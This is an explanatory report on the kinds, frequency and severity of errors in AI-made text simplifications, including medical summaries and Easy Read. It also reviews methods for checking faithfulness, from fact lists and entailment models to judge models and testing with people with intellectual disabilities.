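If missing an error is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the app should flag claims with more than a 17% chance of being wrong. If it is 20 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 4.8%, and at 100 times it is about 1%. Because a checker's score is not necessarily a probability, a developer needs to measure how often claims with each score are wrong, using a sample of claims that people have checked, preferably about blind users' photos.

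The table applies the rule to 1,000 sentences, of which 65 are wrong, the error rate Saito and colleagues found for GPT-5. The detection rates are estimates for a checker as good as Gemini 3 Pro was on those captions, assuming that the checker's scores for correct and incorrect sentences form two bell curves of equal width. The costs are invented, and the calculation assumes that a flagged error does no harm.

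| Setting | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Cost if *R* = 5 | Cost if *R* = 20 | Cost if *R* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 65 | 0 | 325 | 1,300 | 6,500 |
| Flag 5% of correct sentences | 17 | 48 | 47 | **287** | 1,007 | 4,847 |
| Flag 20% of correct sentences | 36 | 29 | 187 | 332 | 767 | 3,087 |
| Flag 50% of correct sentences | 55 | 10 | 468 | 518 | **668** | 1,468 |
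| Flag everything | 65 | 0 | 935 | 935 | 935 | **935** |

When *R* is 5, as it might be for the colour of a cushion, the best setting catches only about a quarter of the errors, because more flags would waste more time than they saved. When *R* is 20, the best setting catches 55 of the 65 errors but also flags half of the correct sentences. When *R* is 100, as it might be for the dose of a medicine, the best setting flags every sentence, which supports suggesting a check by a sighted person for every medicine label.

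## Errors in AI simplifications: kinds, frequency and severity

An image description should contain nothing the photo does not support, but a simplified document often has to leave out information and add explanations of difficult words. An omission is an error only if the reader needed the missing information, and an addition is an error only if it is false or distracting.

### Necessary and harmful omissions

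*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) treats a text as a set of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "landlord – repairs – fault". *S* is the set of facts in the source, *G* is the set in the generated text, and *I* is the set that matters for the purpose of the simplification. Some facts in *I* may be missing from the source, such as the meaning of a word that its author expected everyone to know.

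Comparing the three sets separates errors from ordinary editing:

- **Necessary omission:** the fact is in *S*, but not in *I* or *G*.
- **Harmful omission:** the fact is in *S* and *I*, but not in *G*.
- **Helpful explanation:** the fact is in *G* and *I*, but not in *S*.
- **Unsupported addition:** the fact is in *G*, but not in *S* or *I*.

*I* depends on the reader, so nobody can work it out from the source alone. Vendeville and colleagues point out that someone simplifying a scientific document for language learners may be able to drop technical details that a non-expert would need to understand the findings. Two careful reviewers with different readers in mind could therefore disagree about whether the same sentence contains an error.

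### Kinds of error

The table illustrates the main kinds of error with an invented source sentence: "Tenants who report a fault in writing can usually get a rent reduction if the landlord does not repair it within 28 days." The last column shows how often annotators found each kind when Vendeville and colleagues applied their classification to simplified sentences from scientific abstracts. A sentence could have several errors.

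| Error | Meaning | Example | Share of annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful omission | Important information is missing | "Your landlord has 28 days to fix a problem." | 19.6% |
| Unsupported addition | New information that the reader does not need | "Some landlords own several homes." | 15.7% |
| Contradiction | Conflicts with the source | "You can get lower rent if the landlord does not fix the problem in 14 days." | 13.5% |
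| Overgeneralisation | Too broad, often because a condition is missing | "You can get lower rent if something breaks." | 11.5% |
| Topic shift | Unrelated to the source's subject | "Short sentences are easier to read." | 5.7% |
| Overspecification | Too narrow | "You can get lower rent if the landlord does not fix your heating in 28 days." | 5.1% |
| Factual falsehood | Conflicts with general knowledge, but not with the source | "A tenant is someone who owns their home." | 0.9% |

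Vendeville and colleagues call a conflict with the source a "faithfulness hallucination" and use "contradiction" for a text that contradicts itself. They assume that the source is true, so if a leaflet gave the wrong deadline and a model corrected it, the correction would count as an error in their classification.

A reviewer needs knowledge from outside the original and simplified texts to recognise a factual falsehood. Comparing the two would show that the definition of a tenant is new, but not that it is wrong.

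The boundaries between categories are not always clear. Vendeville and colleagues use the same example for both overgeneralisation and loss of information. The source reports that aspirin made heart attacks less likely among the over-50s, but not among younger patients. The simplification says, "It reduces the risk of heart attack." Omitting the age limit is worse than just leaving readers less informed, because the remaining sentence could persuade a 40-year-old to take aspirin that would not help.

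The sentences came from language-model systems entered in a 2024 competition. Annotators marked at least one error in 69% of the 2,659 annotations, but this includes faults in grammar, punctuation and formatting. The annotators often disagreed. When five of them judged the same 104 sentences, all five agreed on whether a sentence contained any error only 39% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.02 for contradictions, falsehoods and topic shifts as a group, and 0.26 for omissions, additions and changes of scope. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, and a different group of annotators could have produced a different ranking.

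### Lost conditions and hedges

Writing simply makes it easier to lose conditions. *Inclusive Easy-to-Read Text Generation for Individuals with Cognitive Impairments* (2025) describes European guidelines under which each sentence should convey only one idea. A condition such as "You must tell the landlord in writing" therefore needs its own sentence, and if a model drops that sentence, the text still reads well.

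Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often AI summaries broaden a study's conclusions. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three changes:

- A finding about particular people becomes a claim about a whole category.
- A result in the past tense becomes a statement in the present tense.
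- A finding becomes a recommendation.

One study concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, leaving out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

The table shows the share of 100 medical abstracts for which a model's summary contained a broader conclusion than the original. Peters and Chin-Yee tested these models in March 2025.

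| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse and, across the whole study, nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Nobody has established why. Minimizing the randomness of the output cut those odds by 76%, but many chatbots do not let users change this setting.

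The short summaries of new research that experts write for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch* were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human summaries. But the human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, so they had less reason to simplify.

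These percentages measure broader wording, and many of the broader statements may be true. Changing "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" in a sentence about coffee and heartbeats counts as an overgeneralisation but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that general statements can make science more accessible. Turning a finding into advice is riskier. One abstract said its results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet for certain patients, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary said doctors should consider it "as a preferred dietary approach".

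Replacing a technical term can also change the meaning. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Accessibility Illusion* (2025) gives the example of a model that simplified "bounded rationality" to "limited thinking ability". The term refers to the way everyone makes decisions with limited time and information. The simplification is inaccurate and could offend a reader with a cognitive disability.

### Shortening and omission

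Research on these errors began before chatbots were common. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022), Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check simplified sentences against the originals for insertions, deletions and substitutions. The workers rated each kind of change 0 (none or trivial), 1 (significant, but the main idea survives) or 2 (the main idea is lost).

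Some errors involved false doubt instead of false certainty. For example, a model changed a medical finding of no difference in complication rates to a statement that there was not enough evidence to tell whether the rates differed. Other errors came from deleting a few words. A licence allowed people to add cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document, but the simplified sentence omitted that phrase and so gave permission to change the original too.

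Google's T5, the best-known model in the test, lost the main idea through deletions in 26.9% of news sentences and through insertions in 7.0%. Professional editors seemed to do worse, at 42.9% and 11.1%. However, the editors had rewritten whole articles for the simplest reading level, so a fact missing from one sentence might have moved to the next. Someone who compares the texts one sentence at a time will count that move as both a deletion and an insertion.

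Sentences that were shortened more tended to have more serious omissions. In the editors' simplifications, sentences with no significant deletion were on average about as long as the originals, while those that had lost the main idea were about half as long.

Per-sentence error rates also understate the risk to someone reading a whole document. If 1% of sentences contain a serious error and the errors are independent, a 30-sentence leaflet has a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>).

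### Fluent text and rare fabrications

Newer models do much better on some tests. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held in 2023 and 2024 to rewrite medical abstracts for the public. Experts rated the output, and the organisers converted the ratings to scores out of 100.

In 2023, the organisers' own system, built on a version of GPT-3.5, scored 97.7 for accuracy, while abstracts rewritten by people averaged 96.2. These scores are averages of sentence ratings of bad (0), middling (50) or good (100), not percentages of correct sentences, so a score of 95 could mean that 5% of sentences were bad or that 10% were middling. The accuracy ratings covered only three sentences from each of 40 abstracts.

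A system can score high on accuracy by changing very little of the text. In 2024, the most accurate system used BART, an older and smaller model, and scored 97.7 for accuracy but 48.8 for simplicity. A system using GPT-4o scored 93.1 for accuracy and 92.3 for simplicity. Readers who cannot understand the original might get no use from the BART version, even though it is accurate.

Ondov and colleagues found that the most fluent systems generally also rated highly for factual accuracy, but fluency was not a reliable sign of accuracy. In 2023, a small model called Falcon 7B scored 87 for fluency and 19 for faithfulness to the source. Part of the low faithfulness score may reflect difficulty in matching its output to the right source sentences, but the output also contained invented details, such as repeated references to 100 eyes.

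The system that outscored the human writers made a much more convincing error. It rewrote abstracts one sentence at a time, but in one case it kept going and wrote what looked like the rest of the abstract, with consistent but invented results. The organisers did not count such fabrications systematically, but they warned that these errors may be "all the more insidious" if people learn to trust systems that are usually right.

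### Simplified medical documents

The largest body of evidence concerns radiology reports, in which specialists describe X-rays and other scans for doctors. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, combined studies published up to November 2025. Across 13 studies, they estimated that 7.2% of simplified reports contained an error (95% confidence interval 5.1–10.0%). Only two studies gave a rate for clinically significant errors, and the estimate was 0.9% (0.6–1.5%). At that rate, about 90 in 10,000 simplified reports would contain an error that could matter to a patient's care.

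The studies differed greatly in their methods and documents, so these averages may not apply to any particular hospital. Most used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Clinicians rated GPT-4's accuracy at 4.77 out of 5 and GPT-3.5's at 4.09, which suggests that the error rate depends heavily on the model. Their average agreement that the simplified reports had no potential for harm was lower, at 3.79 out of 5.

The results for hospital discharge summaries were more worrying. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 in mid-2023 to simplify 50 summaries. Two doctors reviewed each simplified version. Of the 100 reviews, 54 gave the top rating for accuracy and 18 raised a safety concern.

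Among the 46 reviews that gave a lower rating, 24 described omissions, four described fabrications, and the other 18 were mixed. In one of the mixed reviews, the summary said the patient had received "water pills for heart problems", which could suggest heart failure when the patient was only resuming their usual medicine. In one of the fabrications, the summary gave chest pain as the patient's reason for coming to hospital, but the original did not mention chest pain.

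The instructions to GPT-4 probably caused many of the omissions, because the researchers wanted a single page. The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338. Simplified radiology reports, by contrast, were often longer than the originals because the models added explanations. Dividing the source into segments may also reduce omissions. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, experts agreed that the text was complete in 78% of ratings when a model simplified the whole document at once and 92% when it worked in segments. They agreed that the text was correct in 85% of ratings for whole documents and 80% for segments, but neither difference was statistically conclusive.

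A third study, *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language*, found no errors in the AI versions, which lost no clinical information and contained no fabrications. The model was ChatGPT-4 Classic, according to *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a review of research on clinic letters. But the AI versions were over 40% longer than the originals, and four of five readability formulas showed no significant improvement. The fifth showed a fall in reading age from 17 to 16. As with BART, the output may have been accurate partly because the language stayed difficult. *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool* reports that when an OpenAI model rewrote radiology findings for a reading level of about age 10, two radiologists judged the output accurate 85% of the time.

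All these measurements are for models from 2025 or earlier. Current models may make fewer errors, but Peters and Chin-Yee's results show that a newer model does not always preserve conditions and limits better than an older one.

### Severity

The size of a change in meaning is a poor guide to its severity. If a simplification of the rent example omitted only "in writing", it would keep the main idea and so get a 1 on the scale used by Devaraj and colleagues. But a tenant who phoned the landlord instead of writing could lose the rent reduction.

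The four-level scale proposed earlier for image descriptions works better here because it rates errors by what happens if the reader relies on the text. The remark about landlords owning several homes is trivial. A paragraph about short sentences wastes the reader's time. Omitting "in writing" is misleading, because the tenant probably won't notice and could lose money. The same kind of omission would be dangerous if it removed the appeal deadline from an eviction notice, because the tenant could lose their home.

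Severity also depends on whether the reader can use the original. Zaretsky and colleagues worried less about omissions than about fabrications, partly because patients could still find the missing information in the original discharge summary. Someone who cannot read the original has little such protection, so reviewers of Easy Read should not treat omissions as the safer kind of error.

### The missing evidence on Easy Read

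There appears to be no published count of fidelity errors in AI-made Easy Read. *Inclusive Easy-to-Read Text Generation for Individuals with Cognitive Impairments* comes close. It evaluates AI-made French texts with automatic scores and 36 questions based on the European guidelines on clear writing, but a text can follow those guidelines and still give the wrong date.

Most of the error rates above come from medical or scientific text for general readers. The simplified radiology reports had an estimated reading age of 11 to 13, and half of the study participants whose education was known had been to university. Easy Read is usually simpler and leaves out more. In the news articles, heavier shortening was associated with worse omissions, so AI-made Easy Read could have a higher rate of harmful omissions than the radiology reports, but nobody has tested this. Easy Read also uses pictures,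 which can mislead readers even when every sentence is correct, and none of these studies counted errors in pictures.

A useful error count would include Easy Read written by people, because trained writers also change and omit things. *Easy Read health information for people with intellectual disabilities* compared how five human-written Easy Read documents and their standard versions represented people with intellectual disabilities, and how the author addressed the reader in each. A count of missing and false facts would not detect a simplification that kept every fact but turned a respectful explanation into an order.

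## Comparing a simplification with its source

To find the errors in a simplified text, a checker has to compare it with the original in both directions. Checking each simplified statement against the original reveals additions and contradictions, but finding omissions requires looking for each point of the original in the simplified text. Many automatic checks make only the first comparison, so a text can pass them even if it leaves out the instruction a reader most needs.

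### Listing facts

The most direct method is to split both texts into short facts and match them. A person can do this with two columns on a sheet of paper, and a language model can do it for thousands of documents. It gives two measures:

- **Precision** = output facts that the source supports ÷ all output facts
- **Recall** = source facts that the output keeps ÷ all source facts

Suppose a medicine label reads: "Take one tablet twice a day with food. Do not take it if you are pregnant. If you get a rash, stop and call a doctor." The simplified version reads: "Take one tablet two times a day. Do not take it if you are pregnant. You may get a rash."

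| Source fact | Kept? |
|---|---|
| Take one tablet each time | Yes |
| Take it twice a day | Yes |
| Take it with food | No |
| Do not take it if you are pregnant | Yes |
| If you get a rash, stop taking it | No |
| If you get a rash, call a doctor | No |

The simplified version contains four facts: the dose, the frequency, the pregnancy warning and the possibility of a rash. The label only implies that the tablets can cause a rash, by explaining what to do about one, but a checker can reasonably accept all four facts. Precision is therefore 4/4, or 100%, and recall is 3/6, or 50%. Measuring only precision would not reveal that the simplified version omits what to do about a rash. A reader who got one might think it was normal and keep taking the tablets.

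A good simplification of a long document may drop more than half of its facts, so a recall of 50% is not always a bad sign. Which facts are missing matters more. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) weights facts by importance when measuring AI answers to open-ended questions. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the answer includes divided by the total weight of all the facts it should include.

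For a medicine label, the weights are better based on potential harm, because advice about a rare reaction can be vital even when it is marginal to the topic. Suppose "with food" has a weight of 1 and each of the other five facts has a weight of 10. These weights are invented, and food matters more with some medicines. The table compares the simplified version with two others that each omit one fact.

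| Version | Missing facts | Recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the version above) | With food; stop; call a doctor | 50% | 59% |
| B | With food | 83% | 98% |
| C | Stop if you get a rash | 83% | 80% |

B and C have the same recall, but weighting shows that C has lost something much more important. Weighting also raises A's score from 50% to 59%, because the important facts it keeps partly make up for those it omits, though knowing the right dose does not protect someone who is having an allergic reaction. A safer rule is to reject any version that lacks a fact with a weight of 10, which rules out A and C but not B.

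These measures also depend on how the checker divides the text. If "stop and call a doctor" counts as one fact, A's recall rises to 3/5, or 60%, although the text is the same. Careless splitting can remove a condition, turning "if you get a rash, stop" into "stop".

Precision has a different weakness. It penalises helpful explanations that are not in the source. For example, "A rash is red or itchy skin" is not on the label but might help the reader, and checking it requires another source. *PlainQAFact* (2025) reports that existing automatic measures are poor at judging such added information, and proposes a method that retrieves outside material to check it.

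### Asking comprehension questions

Another way to check whether a simplification has kept the meaning is to have people read only the simplified version and then answer questions about the original. *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (Agrawal and Carpuat, 2023) used this method with 60 paragraphs from *Guardian* articles that a website had adapted for English learners. Each paragraph came with three multiple-choice questions, such as what happens to a typical drone when it loses contact with its operator.

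Each paragraph had 11 versions: the original, a simplification by a human editor and the output of nine automatic systems. The 112 participants were native English speakers, so that wrong answers would mostly reflect problems with the text rather than difficulty with the language. Each participant read six paragraphs. One person answered each question for each version, giving 1,980 answers. Each question had one correct answer, three wrong ones and an option saying that the passage did not support the question or its answers.

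| Version | Correct answers | Plausible misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% | 6.1% |
| Human simplification | 77.2% | 5.6% |
| MUSS, the best automatic system | 76.1% | 6.7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 74.4% | 9.4% |
| Keep It Simple, the worst system | 20.5% | 7.2% |

The original and the best automatic system differ by only four questions out of 180, which could easily be due to chance. Participants marked at least 14% of questions as unanswerable for every automatic system, but they also marked 12–14% as unanswerable for the texts that people had written, often because the answer required a complex inference. The 14% therefore doesn't measure the share of facts that the systems lost.

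A comprehension test, like the question list for medicine boxes, can reveal only the omissions it asks about, and Agrawal and Carpuat acknowledge that theirs does not measure completeness. If the questions about the tablets covered only the dose and pregnancy, readers of version A could get full marks. Asking "What should you do if you get a rash?" would expose the omission, although some readers might answer "call a doctor" from common sense. The question writer should work from the source, start with the facts that could cause the most harm if missed, and finish before seeing the simplification.

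Agrawal and Carpuat also gave the questions to a question-answering model. Its answers ranked the nine systems in a similar order to the human participants' answers (a correlation of 0.84), but could not reliably separate systems of similar quality. This method could help a developer identify a very bad system, but a publisher still has to check the particular leaflet it wants to print.

### Entailment models

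An *entailment model* takes two passages and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. To look for additions, a checker gives it the source first and then a sentence from the output. To look for omissions, the checker gives it the output first and then a sentence from the source. The instruction "If you get a rash, stop taking it" does not follow from version A of the tablet text, so the checker would flag it as missing.

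*InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) tested this way of finding omissions. Three annotators with training in linguistics compared 104 medical abstracts with simplifications by GPT-4. They imagined a patient who wanted to understand the study, and wrote 1,000 questions and answers about what that patient would miss. In about three-quarters of cases the information had become too vague, and in the rest it had disappeared. For example, one abstract said that an exercise improved the function of an artery in the arm, but the simplification said it improved "arm function".

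The researchers then had a language model split each abstract into facts, and used an entailment model to test whether each fact followed from the simplification. This method found, at least in part, 43% of the losses the annotators had identified. GPT-4 found 32% when they asked it to do the whole task in one step. The entailment method also raised more false alarms, since the simplified text already fully answered 25.5% of its questions, compared with 8.5% of GPT-4's.

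A 43% detection rate is too low for a safety check, though it may understate what the method found. The annotators often chose different passages in the same document, so some of the losses that only the method identified may also have mattered to a patient.

Newer entailment checks are better at finding additions. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to detect unwanted content in simplified medical texts. Condrey trained an entailment model on 350,000 labelled examples. For each simplified sentence, the system selects the most relevant source sentence and checks whether the source supports it. The system scored 0.81 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faulty and sound text, while the best team scored 0.82.

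The competition covered five kinds of error, including repetition, unsupported content and instructions to the model left in the text. It did not cover omission, so a system could get a perfect score and still approve version A. Selecting a single source sentence could also hide the loss of a condition. For example, "You can get lower rent" may follow from one sentence in a tenancy guide even if the next sentence limits this to people who complained in writing.

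Condrey also observes that unwanted content tends to cluster near the end of a document. A reviewer with time to check only part of a text for additions could start there, but this would not help find omissions.

### Judge models and ensembles

A *judge model* is a language model that scores a text according to written instructions. It can assess several qualities at once, but may conflate them. *DETECT* (Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) compared three small judge models with three German-speaking experts on 360 simplified sentences. The models' average scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.77 for preserving meaning, but only 0.28 for simplicity.

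The experts' scores for simplicity and meaning were only weakly correlated (0.25), whereas the judges' scores for the two were strongly correlated (0.82). The judges may have been scoring their general impression of each sentence. In one group of sentences, the judges gave overall scores between 40 and 100 when the experts gave less than 20. This is a particular risk for Easy Read, because a judge could wrongly rate a text as faithful to its source because it is very simple.

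In the scoring system, if the score for simplicity, meaning or fluency is below 25 out of 100, the lowest of the three becomes the overall score. Readability therefore cannot make up for a serious loss of meaning, as long as the judge notices the loss.

An *ensemble* combines several checkers in the hope that they make different mistakes. At CLEF 2025, the previous year's competition, teams had to find spurious content in simplified scientific texts, a task set out by Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2*. Marturi and Elwazzan (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, combined four checkers:

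- a classifier trained to recognise spurious sentences without seeing the source
- a score for how similar each sentence is to the source
- an entailment model
- Llama 3.3 70B as a judge

A small neural network combined their results into one decision. The ensemble's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of spurious sentences found, was 0.95. A program that flagged every sentence would have scored about the same, because the published results imply that about 90% of the test sentences were spurious. About 90% of its flags would be correct and it would find every spurious sentence, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.9 × 1 ÷ (0.9 + 1), or about 0.95.

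A checker cannot raise its AUROC, the measure used earlier for image checkers, by flagging everything. The ensemble and the judge alone both scored 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5, so by this measure the other three checkers added nothing. The entailment model, which had no special training for the task, scored 0.53.

The classifier's F1 was also 0.95, although its input did not include the source. It can learn what spurious sentences tend to look like, but without the source it cannot detect that "Take two tablets a day" is wrong when the label specifies one.

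Marturi and Elwazzan gave their judge three worked examples. In one, the simplified sentence omits the source's mention of trading restrictions such as borrowing limits, and the sample answer rates it only 0.1 out of 1 for spuriousness. This is reasonable in a test for additions, but a publisher who reused the instructions to check leaflets would get scores that understate omissions. In a separate task on types of error, Marturi and Elwazzan's best system had an F1 of 0.76 for recognising sentences with no error, but only 0.37 for the group of errors that includes overgeneralisation and lost information.

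### Why similarity scores reward copying

Similarity scores compare two texts the way CLIPScore compares an image and a caption. No text is more similar to the source than the source itself, so a system that changes nothing gets a perfect score. Replacing difficult words and splitting long sentences usually lowers the score, even if the meaning stays the same.

Deleting "not" from the medicine label keeps 25 of its 26 words but tells pregnant readers to take the tablets. A careful Easy Read version might change most of the words and still keep every instruction.

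*CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025* (Ayesh, Gutiérrez-Rolón and Alva-Manchego, 2025) gives similarity scores for AI and human simplifications of Spanish local news. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.2's versions had an average similarity to the source of 0.87, compared with 0.85 for the human versions. Choosing by similarity would therefore have favored the AI versions, although they scored worse on a readability formula. One of the model's recurring mistakes was to return the original unchanged.

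Developers sometimes have to discourage copying explicitly. Condrey built a system that writes several simplifications and picks the best. The share of source words a version keeps makes up 40% of its score, so the system needs a separate penalty for exact copies.

*Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simpler outputs often had lower similarity scores, and interprets this as a trade-off between simplicity and preserving meaning. But the lower scores could partly reflect different wording, and a similarity score alone cannot distinguish changed wording from lost meaning.

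### Automatic post-editing

In automatic post-editing, a model revises a draft that it or another model has written. Calleja, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) applied this method to Spanish texts in *Text Adaptation to Plain Language and Easy Read via Automatic Post-Editing Cycles*. Llama 3.1 8B receives the source, the draft, writing guidelines and five examples, then criticises the draft and rewrites it. The program scores the new version on its similarity to the source and on its readability, which is calculated only from the length of sentences and words. It keeps the new version if the average of the two scores has risen, and repeats the process five times.

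If both scores run from 0 to 100, an edit that gains ten points for readability can lose nine for similarity and still pass. The system came second in a competition for Easy Read, but the competition used similar automatic scores. Calleja and colleagues published examples that reveal errors these scores did not prevent:

- A plain-language draft correctly said that a swimming championship would run from 29 June to 3 July. The final version said "from 29 to 3 July".
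- An Easy Read draft named the auditorium where a family concert would take place. The final version omitted it, and the only building it mentioned was the theatre where people could get tickets.

Someone relying on the second text could go to the wrong building. Listing the facts would have caught both errors, because the draft had the right information and the final version did not. Calleja and colleagues did not ask people to evaluate the texts, though they call evaluation by experts or intended readers the best option.

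Post-editing can also aim to keep a simplification faithful to its source. Marturi and Elwazzan told Llama 3.3 70B to remove anything from a simplification that the source did not support. In one test, the edited texts were closer to human-written summaries in their wording. But the edits also undid much of the simplification, raising the average length from 48% to 96% of the source's and the reading level from about US grade 8 to grade 13. The evaluation used only automatic scores, so it does not show how many factual errors the editing removed.

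### Google's generate-and-check loop

Developers can use a checker to improve the instructions they give the model, instead of correcting each text. Google's researchers did this in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. Gemini 1.5 Flash simplified 123 short texts, and a second Gemini model rated the results for readability from 1 to 10. A third model broke each source into claims and looked for each one in the simplified version. It also listed any claims that appeared only in the simplification.

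Each error had a penalty:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Missing claim | 2 |
| Lost detail | 1 |
| Lost nuance or connotation | 2 |
| False addition | 4 |
| Off-topic addition | 1 |
| Distortion of a claim | 1, 3 or 4, depending on severity |

The program added up the penalties for each text and divided by 10. The score for a set of instructions was the average readability minus the average error score. Another Gemini model then tried to improve the instructions, and the researchers stopped the process after 824 rounds, when the scores had levelled off.

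Under this formula, a gain in readability can outweigh missing facts. The three facts missing from version A of the tablet text would lower its score by 3 × 2 ÷ 10 = 0.6 points, so a one-point increase in readability would more than offset them. The program could therefore select a set of instructions that often caused such omissions because it produced more readable texts. The penalties also depend on the type of error instead of the harm it could cause. Omitting "with food" lowers the score as much as omitting "stop if you get a rash", and a false addition lowers it twice as much as either.

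All the models in the loop were versions of Gemini, so the checker might share some of the writer's misreadings. The loop also selected instructions for later use but did not check each new text. Instructions that work well on average can still produce a dangerous error in a particular leaflet.

### Who the trial tested

The same researchers then tested the final system in a randomised trial with 4,563 adults. The trial used 31 texts on six subjects: biomedical research, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computing. Each participant read texts on one subject, in the original version, the simplified version or both, and answered two multiple-choice questions per text. Some could look back at the text while answering. The researchers wrote the questions without seeing the simplifications, so they could not favour facts that the system had kept.

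Among participants who could look back at the text, those who read the original answered 44.3% of questions correctly, and those who read the simplified version answered 48.2% correctly. The gain was 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). It was largest for biomedical research, at 14.6 points, and was 3.5 points for legal texts.

Participants given the simplified text also felt more confident and found the task easier. These improvements were clearer than the gain in accuracy, and the researchers warn that confidence is a poor measure of comprehension. Readers of the simplified version did worse on some questions, but the trial was too small to show whether this was due to chance or to distortions in the text.

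The participants came from an online survey panel and all used English as their main language. The researchers excluded anyone who reported a background in the subject of the texts. About two-thirds of the participants were extremely confident in their English, 46% had a college or postgraduate degree, and at most 3% had not finished high school. The study reports no results for people with intellectual disabilities.

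The trial therefore does not establish that the system helps those readers. The system's output was also much harder to read than Easy Read. For example, one simplified passage about a lung disease contains the clause "the body makes more immunomodulatory factors, substances that control the immune system". People with intellectual disabilities might benefit more than the trial's participants did because the originals were less accessible to them, or they might not benefit at all because the simplified versions were still too difficult.

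## Testing simplified text with people with intellectual disabilities

Google's trial reported no results for people with intellectual disabilities, but organisations that publish Easy Read have long asked them to test drafts. Testers read a draft and say what is unclear. This can show that the text is understandable, but not that it is faithful to its source.

### Rules and logos

Inclusion Europe, an association of people with intellectual disabilities and their families, set out European rules for Easy Read in *Information for all* (2010). One rule is to always involve people with intellectual disabilities. They can help decide what to write about, what to say and where to publish it, and they can check how easy the text is to understand.

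Inclusion Europe also tells writers to give readers all the information they need and no more. Testers can say when a text is too long, but they can seldom say whether it is complete.

Some of the rules make a text less exact on purpose, such as the rule to avoid percentages and big numbers and use words like "few" and "many" instead. If a leaflet turned a 2% risk of a side effect into "many people feel sick", testers would understand the sentence and have no reason to question it.

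Publishers can use Inclusion Europe's easy-to-read logo without asking permission. Inclusion Europe says they only have to follow the rules and print a credit line, so the logo doesn't prove that anyone outside the publisher checked the text.

Šveřepa and El Amrani, Inclusion Europe's chief executive and its easy-to-read editor, often see texts that have the short lines of Easy Read but follow hardly any of the rules. Some of these texts carry the logo. When Inclusion Europe asks for changes, some organisations remove the logo instead.

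Britain has two newer sets of rules. Photosymbols, the company behind EasyMaker, published *The Easy Read Standard* in January 2026. It covers words, pictures, design and the involvement of people with learning disabilities, and draws on research with more than 100 of them. A working group of over 50 people from more than 30 organisations has been writing the other set, the UK Easy Read Standards. Disability Equality Scotland, a charity that helped start the group, says in *UK Easy Read Standards* that the standards have been tested with Easy Read users since September 2025 and are due to launch publicly in October 2026.

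### A testing session

Inclusion Europe's *Do not write for us without us* explains how to run a test. Suppose a housing office wants to test a leaflet about the rent rule from the earlier example. Under that rule, tenants who report a fault in writing can usually get a rent reduction if the landlord does not repair it within 28 days. The draft reads: "Tell your landlord if something is broken. Your landlord has 28 days to fix it. After 28 days, you can usually pay less rent."

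1. The office chooses testers with a range of abilities, including some who have tested documents before and some who have not. At least some of them should have had no part in writing the leaflet. It tests the draft with individuals and with a group.
2. The organiser explains what the testers will do, and warns them that the office may not be able to act on every comment. For example, it cannot change the name of an organisation because the name is hard to read. The organiser allows plenty of time and, if possible, pays the testers.
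3. The testers read the draft, highlight confusing words, and write down or say their questions. A supporter can read it aloud to people who cannot read.
4. The organiser asks open questions, such as "What is this document about?" and "What did you understand?" The organiser avoids asking "Is it easy to understand?" because people can say yes without having understood anything.
5. The organiser asks whether the testers need more information, and what they think of the content and layout.
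6. The writer revises the draft, and the office tests it again.

One tester might highlight the word "usually". Another might ask whether to phone or write to the landlord, which would show that the draft has left out "in writing". A third might explain the leaflet as "I phone my landlord, and after 28 days I pay less." An organiser who had read only the draft would conclude that this tester had understood it perfectly, but one who knew the original would spot the problem.

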